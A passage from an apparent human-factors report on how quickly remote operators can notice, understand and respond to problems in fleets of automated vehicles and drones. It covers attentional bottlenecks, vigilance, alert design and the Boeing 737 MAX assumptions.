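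Meyer and Kieras (1997), in *A Computational Theory of Executive Cognitive Processes and Multiple-Task Performance*, argued that people make decisions one at a time as a strategy. In their theory, people can make several decisions in parallel but hold back the second to give the responses in the right order. Others suggest that people make decisions one at a time to avoid confusion. Otermans, Parton and Szameitat (2021), in *The working memory costs of a central attentional bottleneck in multitasking*, explain that someone working on two decisions at once may have trouble keeping track of which response belongs to which stimulus. Working on one at a time removes this problem, so it could be the best strategy even for people who can make both decisions at once.

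There is good evidence that people can start the second decision before finishing the first. In experiments reported in *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* (Hirsch, Koch and Strobach, 2025), people respond to two tasks, for example by pressing a left or right key and then saying "left" or "right". They press the left key more slowly when they are about to say "right", so they must already be preparing the word while choosing the key. This interference disappears or even reverses after a trial in which the key and word conflicted, so people can adjust how strongly they protect the first task from the second.

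People don't seem to make decisions one at a time purely by choice, however. Yue and colleagues cite experiments in which people continued to queue their decisions even though working in parallel was more efficient and earned them more money. The most plausible account is that people begin processing parts of the second decision before finishing the first, but cannot complete two unfamiliar decisions at once, even when they want to.

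People can control the order in which they do tasks. Otermans and colleagues report that people tend to prepare for the same order as in the previous trial but can change it when they need to. An operator with two stopped vehicles can therefore choose which to help first, even if helping both at once is impossible.

### Separate senses and shorter steps

Pilots and drivers do some things at the same time. In *Multiple Resources and Performance Prediction*, Wickens (2002) attributed this to people having several mental resources. Two tasks interfere less if they use different senses, kinds of information (spatial or verbal) and kinds of response. An operator can watch a map and listen to a colleague more easily than watch a map and read a message.

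Yue and colleagues had people respond to a sound with an eye movement and to a visual signal with a finger. The second response was still half a second late, although the tasks had almost no senses or movements in common. This is compatible with Wickens's theory, in which tasks also compete for the resources used in thinking. It also means that moving information from the screen to a loudspeaker will not let an operator decide about two vehicles at once.

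Even tasks without a decision can delay each other. Szameitat, Vanloo and Müller (2016), in *Central as well as Peripheral Attentional Bottlenecks in Dual-Task Performance*, reanalysed a study in which 16 people pressed one button whenever they heard a syllable and another whenever they saw a face. Neither task required a choice, but the second response was still delayed. The researchers attribute this to another bottleneck at the point where a movement starts, so the C stages in the equation cannot overlap completely. The delay is too short to matter much for an operator who needs a minute to respond.

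The central stage of a decision may be a series of short steps rather than a single block. In *Threaded Cognition* (2008), Salvucci and Taatgen describe each task as a thread that uses vision, memory, the hands and other resources as needed. Only one thread can use each resource at a time. The central resource applies simple rules that take about 50 ms each, and another thread can use it between rules. On this account, a decision of 835 ms would consist of several such steps, with pauses for memory retrieval in between.

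This theory can also account for the queue that Yue and colleagues found. Both tasks required people to recall an arbitrary pairing, and people can retrieve only one thing from memory at a time. A scanner that records every 199 ms is too slow to distinguish a series of 50 ms steps from one continuous decision. The two accounts make similar predictions for short tasks but differ considerably for long problems, because a thread that often pauses leaves time for another to run.

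### What practice changes

The strongest challenge to a fixed bottleneck comes from training. In *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance*, Schumacher and colleagues (2001) had people press a key to show where a visual stimulus appeared and say a number to identify a tone. The two stimuli came at the same time, and neither task had priority. After several practice sessions, people did both tasks at once almost as quickly as they did either one alone.

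Practice may allow two decisions to run in parallel, or it may shorten the first enough that the second doesn't have to wait. In the equation, s is zero when the stimuli appear together, so the second decision waits only if A1 + B1 is longer than A2. Suppose practice has cut the first decision to 50 ms, and the tone takes 60 ms longer to perceive than the visual stimulus. The first decision then ends 10 ms before the second can begin, so there is no delay even though the two never overlap. Near-perfect performance therefore shows that practice can remove the delay, but not necessarily that it removes the bottleneck.

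Either way, the benefit depends on repetition. Schumacher's participants saw the same few stimuli repeatedly, and each always required the same response. Operators have some tasks like this, such as acknowledging an alert or entering a standard command, and can probably learn to do them with little effect on their other work. Practice helps least with the decisions behind those commands, because the situations left to operators tend to be unusual. If a situation came up often enough for an operator to respond without thinking, developers would have good reason to automate the response.

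### Why the limit might exist

The brain seems to have enough nerve cells to make several decisions at once. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) cite a realistic simulation of a simple decision that needed only 2,000 nerve cells. Hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. If the brain has room for many parallel decisions, the reason people make them one at a time more likely lies in how the circuits connect.

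Zylberberg, Fernández Slezak and colleagues (2010), in *The Brain's Router*, propose that the brain's flexibility limits it to serial thought. People can connect almost any stimulus to any response after a single instruction. The brain cannot have a dedicated pathway for every possible combination, so it must set up connections as needed through a shared network, which they call a router.

Researchers built a simulation to see how people might make decisions one at a time. Two simulated senses feed into a router, which is connected to the possible responses. Another group of cells holds the instructions for each task and prepares the matching part of the router. The cells for different tasks inhibit each other, so only one task can be active at a time. When two stimuli arrive close together, the simulated senses process both, and the second waits in a short-term store until the router is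 free. The simulation's response times closely resemble those of people.

The simulation shows that a router could produce the refractory period, but not that a router has to work serially. Zylberberg and colleagues built the inhibition between tasks into the model and added a circuit to keep the responses in order. They also simulated only a few tasks, and did not settle how a limited number of cells could encode the huge range of tasks that people can learn.

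Musslick and Cohen (2021), in *Rationalizing Constraints on the Capacity for Cognitive Control*, argue that doing tasks one at a time prevents them from interfering with each other. The brain learns faster if it reuses what it already knows, so different tasks come to share internal representations. Two tasks interfere when they need the same representation for different purposes at the same time.

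A classic demonstration uses colour words printed in a different colour, such as "red" in green ink. Naming the ink colour and reading the word both use the representation of colour names. Xie and Alanwar (2026) report in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that people in the original experiment took 110.3 seconds to name the ink colours of 100 such words, and 63.3 seconds to name the colours of 100 plain squares. Reading the words was no slower than usual, because people have practised it far more.

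This account fits the training results well, because practising two tasks together could gradually give each its own representation, so that people no longer have to do them one at a time. It also explains why people can end up doing two tasks one at a time even when the tasks seem to have nothing in common, such as Yue and colleagues' sounds and colours. Someone who has just learned 16 arbitrary pairings probably relies on general-purpose representations for all of them, though the experiment didn't test this.

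#### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister measure the limit by estimating how much information people process per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A good typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Estimates for other activities range from about 5 bits per second for choosing between flashing lights to around 40 for speech, while the senses take in roughly a billion bits per second.

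The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski have objected to the figure of 10 bits. According to Xie and Alanwar's summary, they accept that the limit appears to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the nervous system. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) quotes Sauerbrei as calling the findings on conscious tasks "airtight". The objection is serious for any claim about the whole brain, but it matters less for vehicle operators because their decisions are deliberate.

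Still, a low rate alone does not show that people think serially, because someone could in principle handle two tasks at once at 5 bits per second each. Zheng and Meister cite the refractory period as separate evidence for serial thought, and say that nobody has convincingly identified the resource that limits it. Meister told Scientific American that the inability to do more than one thing at a time is "a deep mystery that almost nothing is known about".

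The rate is also a poor guide to how long an operator will take. Choosing between eight equally likely responses requires 3 bits. Yue and colleagues' participants spent about 835 ms on the central decision, or 3.6 bits per second. This agrees with *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (2016), which puts the capacity for controlled decisions at 3 to 4 bits per second. At this rate, someone supervising small drones could choose between the six options listed earlier in less than a second. An operator who needs a minute is spending nearly all of it working out what is going on.

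### From one-second choices to minute-long problems

If the equation applied directly to operators, it would predict how long a second robot waits for attention. Suppose an operator needs 60 seconds to deal with one robot, and a second robot stops 10 seconds after the first. If the whole minute counted as a single central stage, the second robot would wait about 50 seconds. The delay in the laboratory is only half a second, so this estimate holds only if a long problem occupies the mind the way a short decision does.

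Research on working memory, which holds information while a person uses it, gives some reason to think that people make complex decisions one at a time. Otermans and colleagues asked people to remember five to seven letters, do a series of short tasks and then recall the letters in order. People recalled fewer letters when they did the tasks in overlapping pairs than when they did them one by one, and two further experiments supported the result. Coordinating two tasks therefore seems to use some of the capacity that people need for remembering. An operator who has to keep one street in mind while dealing with another is likely to forget some of the details.

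A second limit is on how many half-finished problems people can keep in mind. In *The Problem State: A Cognitive Bottleneck in Multitasking*, Borst, Taatgen and van Rijn (2010) had people alternate between subtracting numbers column by column and typing words letter by letter. In the harder versions, people had to remember whether they had borrowed from the next column, or which letter of the word came next. When both tasks were hard, people were slower and made more errors than the difficulty of each task would predict. The researchers conclude that the problem state, their name for the store that keeps intermediate results ready for use, can hold results from only one problem at a time.

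Operators depend heavily on intermediate results. Someone helping the delivery robot at the roadworks may know that the ramp is usable but still be checking the lorry. If they turn to another robot at that moment, they will probably have to work out some of this again afterwards, and how long that takes depends on the interruption.

Chess is an example on the right timescale. Zheng and Meister note that even grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although a player who could examine several at once would have a great advantage. This shows that deep thought is serial, but because the moves all belong to one game, it provides little evidence about how people handle two separate problems.

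None of these experiments gave people two unfamiliar problems lasting a minute each. The claim that operators must finish with one vehicle before they can make progress on another is therefore an inference, and probably too strong. A minute-long problem contains pauses when there is nothing to decide, for example while a camera turns, a robot edges forward or a colleague looks something up. Threaded cognition predicts that people can use these pauses for another task.

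An operator could save a lot of time by using the pauses in one problem to think about another. If two problems each need 40 seconds of thought and contain 20 seconds of pauses, dealing with them one after the other takes 120 seconds. An operator who uses every pause could finish both in little more than 80 seconds, plus the time it takes to restore the problem state at each switch. A two-second pause is probably too short to be worth using, but a 20-second pause may well be long enough.

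Existing records of operators at work cannot show how often they think about one vehicle while another is selected. In Cummings and Mitchell's data, for example, an operator who did this would appear to be handling one aircraft at a time. Calculations that assume the operator is fully occupied with one vehicle until its problem is solved may therefore overestimate how long the next vehicle waits, especially if the problems involve long pauses.

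## Noticing that a vehicle needs attention

Operators cannot deal with a vehicle's problem, or plan to, until they know about it. Most of the waiting in the experiment with four simulated aircraft happened because operators had not noticed a problem. Operators can spot a problem while scanning the fleet, or a vehicle can detect its own problem and alert them. Alerts are usually faster, but only scanning can find a problem that the vehicle has missed.

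### How long a scan takes

Suppose the operator looks at N vehicles in turn, for d seconds each, and then starts again. One round takes Nd seconds. A problem can begin at any point in the round, so on average half a round passes before the operator next looks at that vehicle. If each look reveals the problem with probability p, finding it takes 1/p looks on average. All but the last of these fail, and each failure costs another full round. The mean delay is therefore:

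**Nd/2 + Nd(1/p − 1) = Nd(1/p − 1/2)**

With ten vehicles and 3 seconds per look, the mean delay is 15 seconds if every look succeeds and 45 seconds if half do. The table gives the mean for other cases, also at 3 seconds per look.

| Vehicles | p = 100% | p = 80% | p = 50% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 s | 11 s | 22.5 s | 67.5 s |
| 10 | 15 s | 22.5 s | 45 s | 135 s |
| 20 | 30 s | 45 s | 90 s | 270 s |

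For a fleet of ten, raising p, the chance that an operator notices a problem in a single look, from 50% to 80% cuts the mean delay as much as removing five vehicles. Shorter looks help only if operators still see what they need to. Cutting each look from 3 seconds to 2 shortens the round by a third, but if p then drops from 90% to 60%, the mean delay rises from 18 to 23 seconds.

Some problems take far longer than the mean to notice. With ten vehicles and p at 50%, the operator misses one problem in eight on the first three looks and takes more than 90 seconds to notice it. Choosing each vehicle to check at random also lengthens the delay. Even if every look succeeded, the average would be 28.5 seconds instead of 15.

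The formula's weakest assumption is that each look gives an independent chance of noticing a problem. If operators miss half of all problems because they don't recognise that kind of problem, they will find the other half in the first round, and looking again will not help.

The sensible baseline for the counting rule here is an operator who is watching the whole fleet but not helping any vehicle. All of the scanning delay in that case counts as appraisal time. If the operator stops scanning to help one vehicle, the delay this adds for the others counts as distraction time.

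### Attention during a long watch

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which Royal Air Force observers watched a clock hand for two hours. The hand moved in steps, and the observers had to report its occasional double steps. Detections fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly. Mackworth recommended limiting such watches to 30 minutes.

Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement, and its size varies a good deal. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reproduces results from three laboratories whose tests had about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to just above 50%, over 80 minutes in one and 120 in the other. In a fleet of ten, the smaller fall would lengthen the mean scanning delay from 20 to 25 seconds, and a fall from 70% to 50% would lengthen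 it from 28 to 45 seconds.

That application overstates the relevance of the laboratory results, because the clock hand's jump was brief, while a stopped robot stays stopped. Klein and Feltmate report that Donald Broadbent concluded in a 1971 review of the field that detection does not decline for signals that last. Operators might still respond more slowly, however. In a 1958 experiment, people took longer to respond to flashes of light as the session went on, and they also missed more of the other signals they were watching for.

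#### What declines

People may report fewer signals because they have become worse at telling a signal from the background (a loss of sensitivity) or because they want stronger evidence before they report anything (a stricter criterion). *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) explains how to distinguish the two. When sensitivity falls, people detect fewer signals and raise more false alarms, whereas a stricter criterion reduces both detections and false alarms.

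This test fails when people raise almost no false alarms to begin with, as in most vigilance experiments. The false alarm rate can barely fall, so a stricter criterion looks the same as lost sensitivity. This is partly why opinion has shifted back and forth. According to Klein and Feltmate, reviewers in the 1970s attributed most of the decline to a stricter criterion. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions then found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority, with a fairly large average effect size of 0.73.

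In 2016, Thomson, Besner and Smilek challenged that result with a task that produced more false alarms. People watched a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals, and some of the other words named animals without four legs. When the researchers compared responses to these two groups of animal names, the criterion still became stricter over time, but sensitivity did not fall. Other psychologists replied that the three researchers had ignored much of the literature. In 2021, McCarley and Yamani found evidence for a stricter criterion, a loss of sensitivity and a third cause, lapses, in which people briefly stop attending altogether. In 2022, a reanalysis of a large online and laboratory study attributed the study's apparent loss of sensitivity to lapses.

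The cause matters to a fleet manager because the remedies differ. A clearer display might make up for lost sensitivity, but it would not help an operator who has stopped looking.

#### Whether it happens at work

Most evidence for the vigilance decrement comes from volunteers doing artificial tasks. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, found only four earlier studies of it in real work. Their own study covers 360 experts who read the mammograms of 1,069,566 women in England and chose their own pace and breaks. Between the start of a session and the 200th woman, the time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds, and the share of women recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. The cancer detection rate did not change significantly.

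That last result is consistent with a modest decline in detection. The researchers estimate that each further five cases multiplied the odds of detection by 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 cases, this compounds to about 8% lower odds, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. The evidence is stronger that the experts became stricter about recalling women, which avoided many unnecessary tests with few or no additional missed cancers.

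Evidence from airports is mixed. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020), security officers examined simulated X-ray images of baggage for an hour and showed no decline, with or without breaks. But *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023), a four-month field study, found that officers detected fewer threats the longer they spent on the task, and that detection fell faster when they were busier.

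Fleet supervision is more like Mackworth's clock than mammography in that an operator may watch for a long time with nothing to decide, while a radiologist has to decide about every image. It would be unwise to assume that operators stay equally alert all shift, but the evidence does not support a fixed 30-minute limit either.

### Rare problems and dependable vehicles

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 1969 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report any row in which one disc was slightly larger. The proportion of such rows ranged from 2% to 36%. When these rows were more common, people detected a larger share of them but also raised more false alarms. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes eye-movement studies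 in which people searching for rare targets looked at fewer objects and gave up sooner, which helps explain why they miss more.

Part of the vigilance decrement may also come from people adjusting to the true rate of signals. They often start a session expecting more signals than they get, then report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. The psychologist Angus Craig's 1978 analysis of 30 published studies strongly supported this account. It implies that as vehicles improve, fleet operators see fewer problems and become less likely to notice the next one.

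Dependable automation has a similar effect, which researchers call complacency. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system dealt with engine faults. Occasionally the system failed to correct a fault, and the person had to do it. People caught about a third of these failures when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it alternated between high and low. The difference disappeared when watching the engine gauges was their only task. Complacency may therefore be partly a sensible way to divide attention when there is too much to watch. Under the counting rule, some of the resulting delay is distraction time.

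People can look straight at something and not notice it. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (Drew, Võ and Wolfe, 2013), 24 radiologists searched lung scans for small nodules. The last case contained an inserted picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it. An operator checking whether robots are moving could likewise look at one moving steadily along the wrong pavement and not notice the problem. Eye tracking would record the look, but p for that problem may be close to zero, however often the operator looks.

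### Alerts and false alarms

An alert saves the operator from having to find the vehicle, but most alerts can be false even if the detector is good. Suppose a fleet's software makes 10,000 checks, of which 10 coincide with a real problem. The software detects 95% of real problems and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other checks:

- real alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- false alerts: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9
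- share of alerts that are real: 9.5 ÷ 109.4 = about 9%

Even if the software found all 10 problems, still only 9% of the alerts would be real. To make half of them real, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.1%. If checking a false alert takes 20 seconds, the operator of the original system spends 33 minutes on false alerts for every 10 real problems.

False alarms also change how people respond to real ones. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted people's work on a task with alarms, and most people responded to about the same share of alarms as were true. If 9% of a system's alerts were real, someone who did the same would ignore about ten out of eleven. That extrapolates well below the rates in the experiment, and a company would presumably forbid operators from ignoring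 alerts. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) found that people also broke off from another task more slowly when a smaller share of the warnings was real.

False alerts do not always slow experienced staff. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, examined 495 warnings that two aircraft were getting too close. Nearly half were false, yet control centres with more false alerts were no slower to respond to the true ones. Controllers did not depend on the alerts because they were already watching the aircraft, and they had often started to act before the alert sounded. An operator with ten robots on ten unfamiliar streets is less likely to have noticed the problem before the alert.

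#### An alert that discouraged intervention

In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) found that an alert can also make people less likely to act. They had 24 people watch videos from simulated fleets of three, five, seven and nine automated vehicles, for 15 minutes per fleet, and call for help when a vehicle was stuck. Each video had a coloured border, a message giving the reason for any stop, and a timer showing how long the vehicle had been stationary. The border normally turned amber once the vehicle had been stationary for 10 seconds.

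The researchers left out the amber alert for one event at the end of each session. Without it, people called for help more often, both when the vehicle was stuck (p = 0.004) and when it was not (p = 0.002). The researchers had expected people to miss more stuck vehicles.

Bogg and Birrell suggest that people feel pressure to act when a vehicle stands still, and that the alert relieves this pressure by showing that the system has registered the stop. A simpler explanation is that the border colour contradicted the timer. Participants had learned that amber meant a stop that was probably temporary and that green meant the vehicle was not stationary. If the border stayed green while the timer kept counting, calling for help was a reasonable response. The stops without an alert also always came at the end of a session, so practice or impatience could have contributed.

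The vehicles' messages had a stronger influence. People helped 92% of the time when a vehicle asked for help and left it alone 94% of the time when it did not. Over half of the unnecessary calls concerned vehicles picking up or dropping off passengers. These stops took 45 seconds on average and gave the viewer no sign of progress.

The experiment measured whether people intervened, not how quickly. Each vehicle also got stuck about once every ten minutes, or almost once a minute across nine vehicles, so the results are little evidence of how well people notice rare problems.

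### Failures the vehicle does not detect

A drone that mistakes a ball for a person will follow the ball and report that it is working normally. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* describes a study in which 26 students familiar with drones watched recordings of simulated missions that included this mistake. The display explained what each drone was doing and why, but when several events happened at once, 83% of the students could not understand or check them all.

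To reduce the amount of information, the interface showed a detailed explanation only when a drone's confidence in its decision was low. For other decisions, a coloured border marked the drone as acting on its own. This reduces the operator's workload, but it draws attention away from drones that are wrong but highly confident, which most need a human check.

Problems that vehicles fail to detect can substantially increase the average delay even when they are rare. Suppose vehicles detect 95% of their problems and the operator notices those alerts in 3 seconds. The operator finds the other 5% by scanning ten vehicles, which takes 45 seconds if a look at a vehicle with a problem reveals it half the time. The mean delay over all problems is then 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 45 = 5.1 seconds.

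Suppose the operator comes to rely on the alerts and only glances at the videos, so that p falls to 10%. An undetected problem then takes 285 seconds to notice, and the overall mean rises to 17 seconds. The operator still responds to every alert in 3 seconds, so a company that measured only those responses would see no change. Its records would contain no start times for undetected problems.

### The response assumed for the Boeing 737 MAX

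Aviation has a well-documented case of designers relying on people to respond faster than they did. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, and automatic software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board examined what Boeing had assumed about pilots when it assessed this hazard.

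Boeing followed guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which let it assume that pilots would take "immediate action" to relieve unexpected forces on the controls. It also assumed that they would recognise continuing nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser, a fault for which they had a memorised procedure. Boeing therefore rated the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The NTSB does not say how many seconds "immediate" means, but a US House committee reported in 2020 that federal guidelines were based on the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds, and that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator.

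Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabiliser directly instead of feeding the software a false sensor reading. The test pilots felt the forces and saw the trim wheel turn, but got none of the other warnings that a faulty sensor would trigger. On the accident flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and other alerts warned that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

The Ethiopian Airlines captain began to correct the first nose-down movement about 12 seconds after it started. Five seconds after he stopped correcting, the software pushed the nose down again. The crew discussed and used the switches that disconnect the automatic trim, but the aircraft was already hard to hold level, and the switches appear to have been back on shortly before the crash. The Lion Air crew countered the software more than 20 times in six minutes without disconnecting it. On that aircraft's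 previous flight, a different crew had the same fault, disconnected the trim after several activations and landed safely.

These pilots noticed quickly that the nose was dropping. They took longer to recognise, among several alerts, that one system was causing it and needed to be switched off. "Immediate action" thus covered both appraisal time and part of situation awareness time, and Boeing had tested neither with all the alerts present. An engineer testing a fleet could easily make the same mistake by triggering a single alert on a quiet screen. The short appraisal time measured this way may not hold when one fault sets off five alerts.

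Among its seven recommendations, the NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and to develop better ways of testing assumptions about pilots. It also called for displays that direct pilots to the most urgent action.

### Faster noticing and its costs

Giving each operator fewer vehicles shortens the scan in proportion, but it costs more in wages than giving operators breaks. Mackworth found that a half-hour rest, or even a telephone call, could reduce or remove the decline in detection, while urging people to pay attention had no effect. In the 1958 experiment with light flashes, pauses of 30 seconds every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. An operator on that schedule is away from the screen for about a tenth of the time, and a colleague has to cover. Breaks may also reset people's judgement, since the mammogram readers called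 back more healthy women for further tests just after a break.

Airports routinely add images of fake weapons to the baggage scans that officers check. Fleet managers could insert simulated faults in the same way. This would make problems less rare and let operators know at once if they missed a simulated one. Mackworth found that such feedback also reduced the decline. But each simulated fault takes up time that operators might need for a real one, and the experiment with discs suggests that operators who expect more problems will also report more that do not exist.

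More sensitive alerts detect more real problems but also produce more false alarms. Engineers can reduce this trade-off by making alerts more insistent the longer they go unanswered. In *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019) timed the warnings in a Tesla from about 2017 when the driver's hands were off the wheel. A message came first, followed by a pulsing border after 2 seconds and beeps after 15. The car began to slow down after 30 seconds, and its hazard lights came on after 37. Such a system can detect whether the driver is holding the wheel, but not whether the driver has seen a hazard ahead.

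Bogg and Birrell propose that a vehicle send confirmations while it is performing as expected and nothing when it is uncertain, so that silence prompts the operator to look. This could expose some failures that produce no alert. But a vehicle that mistakenly assessed its performance as normal would still send its confirmation. Operators would also have to notice that a message was missing, which is probably harder than noticing one that appears.

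A more radical solution is to have operators respond only to alerts instead of watching the vehicles. Cabrall and colleagues surveyed influential research on keeping supervisors engaged and found that fewer than about 5% of studies recommended avoiding the supervisory role altogether. Operators who respond only to alerts can do other work in between and never get tired of scanning. But if a vehicle does not detect a failure, the operator won't learn of it until a passenger or someone in the street reports it.

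## Understanding the situation of one vehicle

Most measurements of how long people need to understand a vehicle's situation come from drivers taking over from a self-driving car. Drivers often have their hands on the wheel within two seconds, but people watching traffic on a screen need about ten seconds to work out where the other cars are, and longer to judge their speeds.

### What the operator has to find out

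A general picture of the fleet gives an operator few of the details needed to help one vehicle. The table continues the example of the delivery robot at the roadworks.

| Question | What a fleet map might show | What the operator still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Where is it? | A dot on a street | Which pavement it is on and which way it faces |
| What surrounds it? | Nothing | A barrier, a ramp and a lorry |
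| What was it trying to do? | Its destination | Whether it meant to go straight on or cross the road |
| Why did it stop? | "Path blocked" | Whether the path is really blocked |
| What will happen next? | A late delivery | The lorry is about to reverse |

If the fleet map shows three robots stopped on the same street, the operator can guess that something is blocking the street before opening any of the videos.

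The reason for the stop matters more to a remote operator than to a driver. A driver who takes the wheel can often steer around an obstacle without knowing why the software failed, but an operator who sends a new route relies on the same software to follow it. If the robot has mistaken a shadow for a kerb, a new route across that shadow will probably fail too.

Cummings and Mitchell's term "cognitive reorientation" suggests that the operator is returning to a vehicle they have dealt with before. Already knowing the street can save them time, but what they remember can mislead them if, for example, a lorry has moved since they last looked.

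### Watching traffic for 1 to 20 seconds

Researchers can time understanding by limiting how long people look at a scene, then testing what they know about it. *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* (Lu, 2020) reports such an experiment at Delft University of Technology. Thirty-four people watched animated clips of a three-lane motorway, seen from a car in the middle lane. Each clip lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and contained four or six other cars, some visible only in the mirrors. Participants then placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked each one as slower than their own car, faster, or the same speed.

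Two groups watched clips of the same 24 traffic situations. The clips of each situation ended at the same moment, but one group's were longer. That group counted the cars more accurately in 21 situations, placed them more accurately in 20 and judged their speeds better in 23.

Participants' counts of cars improved little after about 9 seconds, and their judgements of position improved little after 12. Their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds, the longest time tested. People have to find a car before they can track it, and the eye-tracking data are consistent with this order. Participants divided their first few seconds about equally between the road ahead and the mirrors, then looked mostly at the road. The speeds were also hard to judge because every car was travelling within 9 km/h of the participant's own speed. A car approaching much faster would presumably be noticed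 sooner.

Operators could need longer than this on a real street. No car braked or changed lane, and participants did not have to explain anything or choose a response. They were also young people at an engineering university, who tend to have good spatial skills. But an operator rarely needs to know the position of every car, and one looking for a single gap in the traffic may find it in a few seconds.

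In a second experiment, Lu had 32 people watch similar clips, some of which showed a car ahead slowing to a stop. They had to choose between braking, swerving left, swerving right and leaving the automation in control. After 9 seconds of a hazardous clip, they chose correctly only 75% of the time. Memory of the traffic was only weakly to moderately related to choosing correctly, so a test of memory for positions is not enough to show that an operator is ready to act.

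### Questions, ratings and body signals

Another established method is to freeze a simulation, blank the screens and ask questions, as Xu and colleagues did with their drone pilots. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, 31 people managed a simulated aircraft for 24 minutes. About every two minutes the simulation paused and they answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of situation awareness. For example, they might have to say whether a fuel pump was on (perception), whether the tank was filling (comprehension) and whether the fuel would fall below its limit within 30 seconds (projection).

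Such questions test knowledge directly, but participants may forget details while answering. Lu's reconstruction task has the same problem. A company also cannot blank an operator's screens while a real vehicle is blocking a junction.

The researchers therefore tried to predict the test scores from eye movements, brain activity, heartbeat, breathing and sweating. On new data, these signals accounted for about 36% of the variation in total scores but none of the variation in comprehension. Sensors like these may detect that an operator is losing track in general, but on this evidence they cannot show whether the operator has understood why a vehicle stopped.

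Asking people to rate their own awareness is easier, but people can feel better or worse informed than they are. In Lu's first experiment, participants who felt they had enough time were not significantly more accurate than the others.

None of these methods directly measures situation awareness time. One way to estimate it is to compare two people given the same problem, one who has just turned to the vehicle and one who has been watching it and already understands:

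**situation awareness time ≈ newcomer's time to command − informed person's time to command**

If the newcomer sends a detour after 30 seconds and the informed person after 10, situation awareness time is about 20 seconds. This estimate is too high if the informed person planned a response before the test began, because the difference then includes some of the newcomer's command time.

### Why takeover time is too short a measure

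Most studies of drivers report takeover time, which runs from the car's request to the start of manual driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports that researchers disagree about when manual driving starts. Some say it starts when the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. Others say it starts with the first deliberate input, usually steering by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way down.

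Touching the wheel shows very little about whether a driver understands the situation. Liang and colleagues cite studies in which the time drivers took to touch it varied little between traffic situations, which suggests that the movement is close to a reflex. Lu describes a simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues in which drivers looked up after 0.5 seconds and held the wheel after 1.5 seconds, but did not check a mirror until about 3 seconds.

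The first deliberate input is more informative, but people can brake or steer before they understand the situation. The largest meta-analysis that Liang and colleagues discuss, by Zhang and colleagues (2019), covers 520 results from 129 studies. Takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds, with results ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

The meta-analysis also found that drivers who had more time available took longer to take over. Takeover time therefore partly reflects the deadline. A driver five seconds from a collision will try to brake within five seconds, whether or not they have checked the lane beside them.

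In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton reviewed earlier experiments and ran their own in a simulator, with no emergency ahead to impose a deadline. Drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control. The average in their research on real roads was about 3 seconds, according to the Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025). Most drivers respond quickly but a few take far longer, so a system designed around the average would leave the slowest without enough time.

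Drivers who are already watching the road respond faster still. Liang and colleagues cite records of 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers, with average response times per manufacturer ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. These were presumably trained test drivers who were supervising the automation and knew the traffic around them before they took over. A remote operator who has just opened a video link does not yet have that knowledge.

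The table puts the figures in order. They come from different experiments, so they do not describe one person's response.

| Time | What happens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | The driver looks up | Gold and colleagues |
| 1.5 s | The driver holds the wheel | Gold and colleagues |
| 2.7 s | The driver takes control, on average | Zhang and colleagues |
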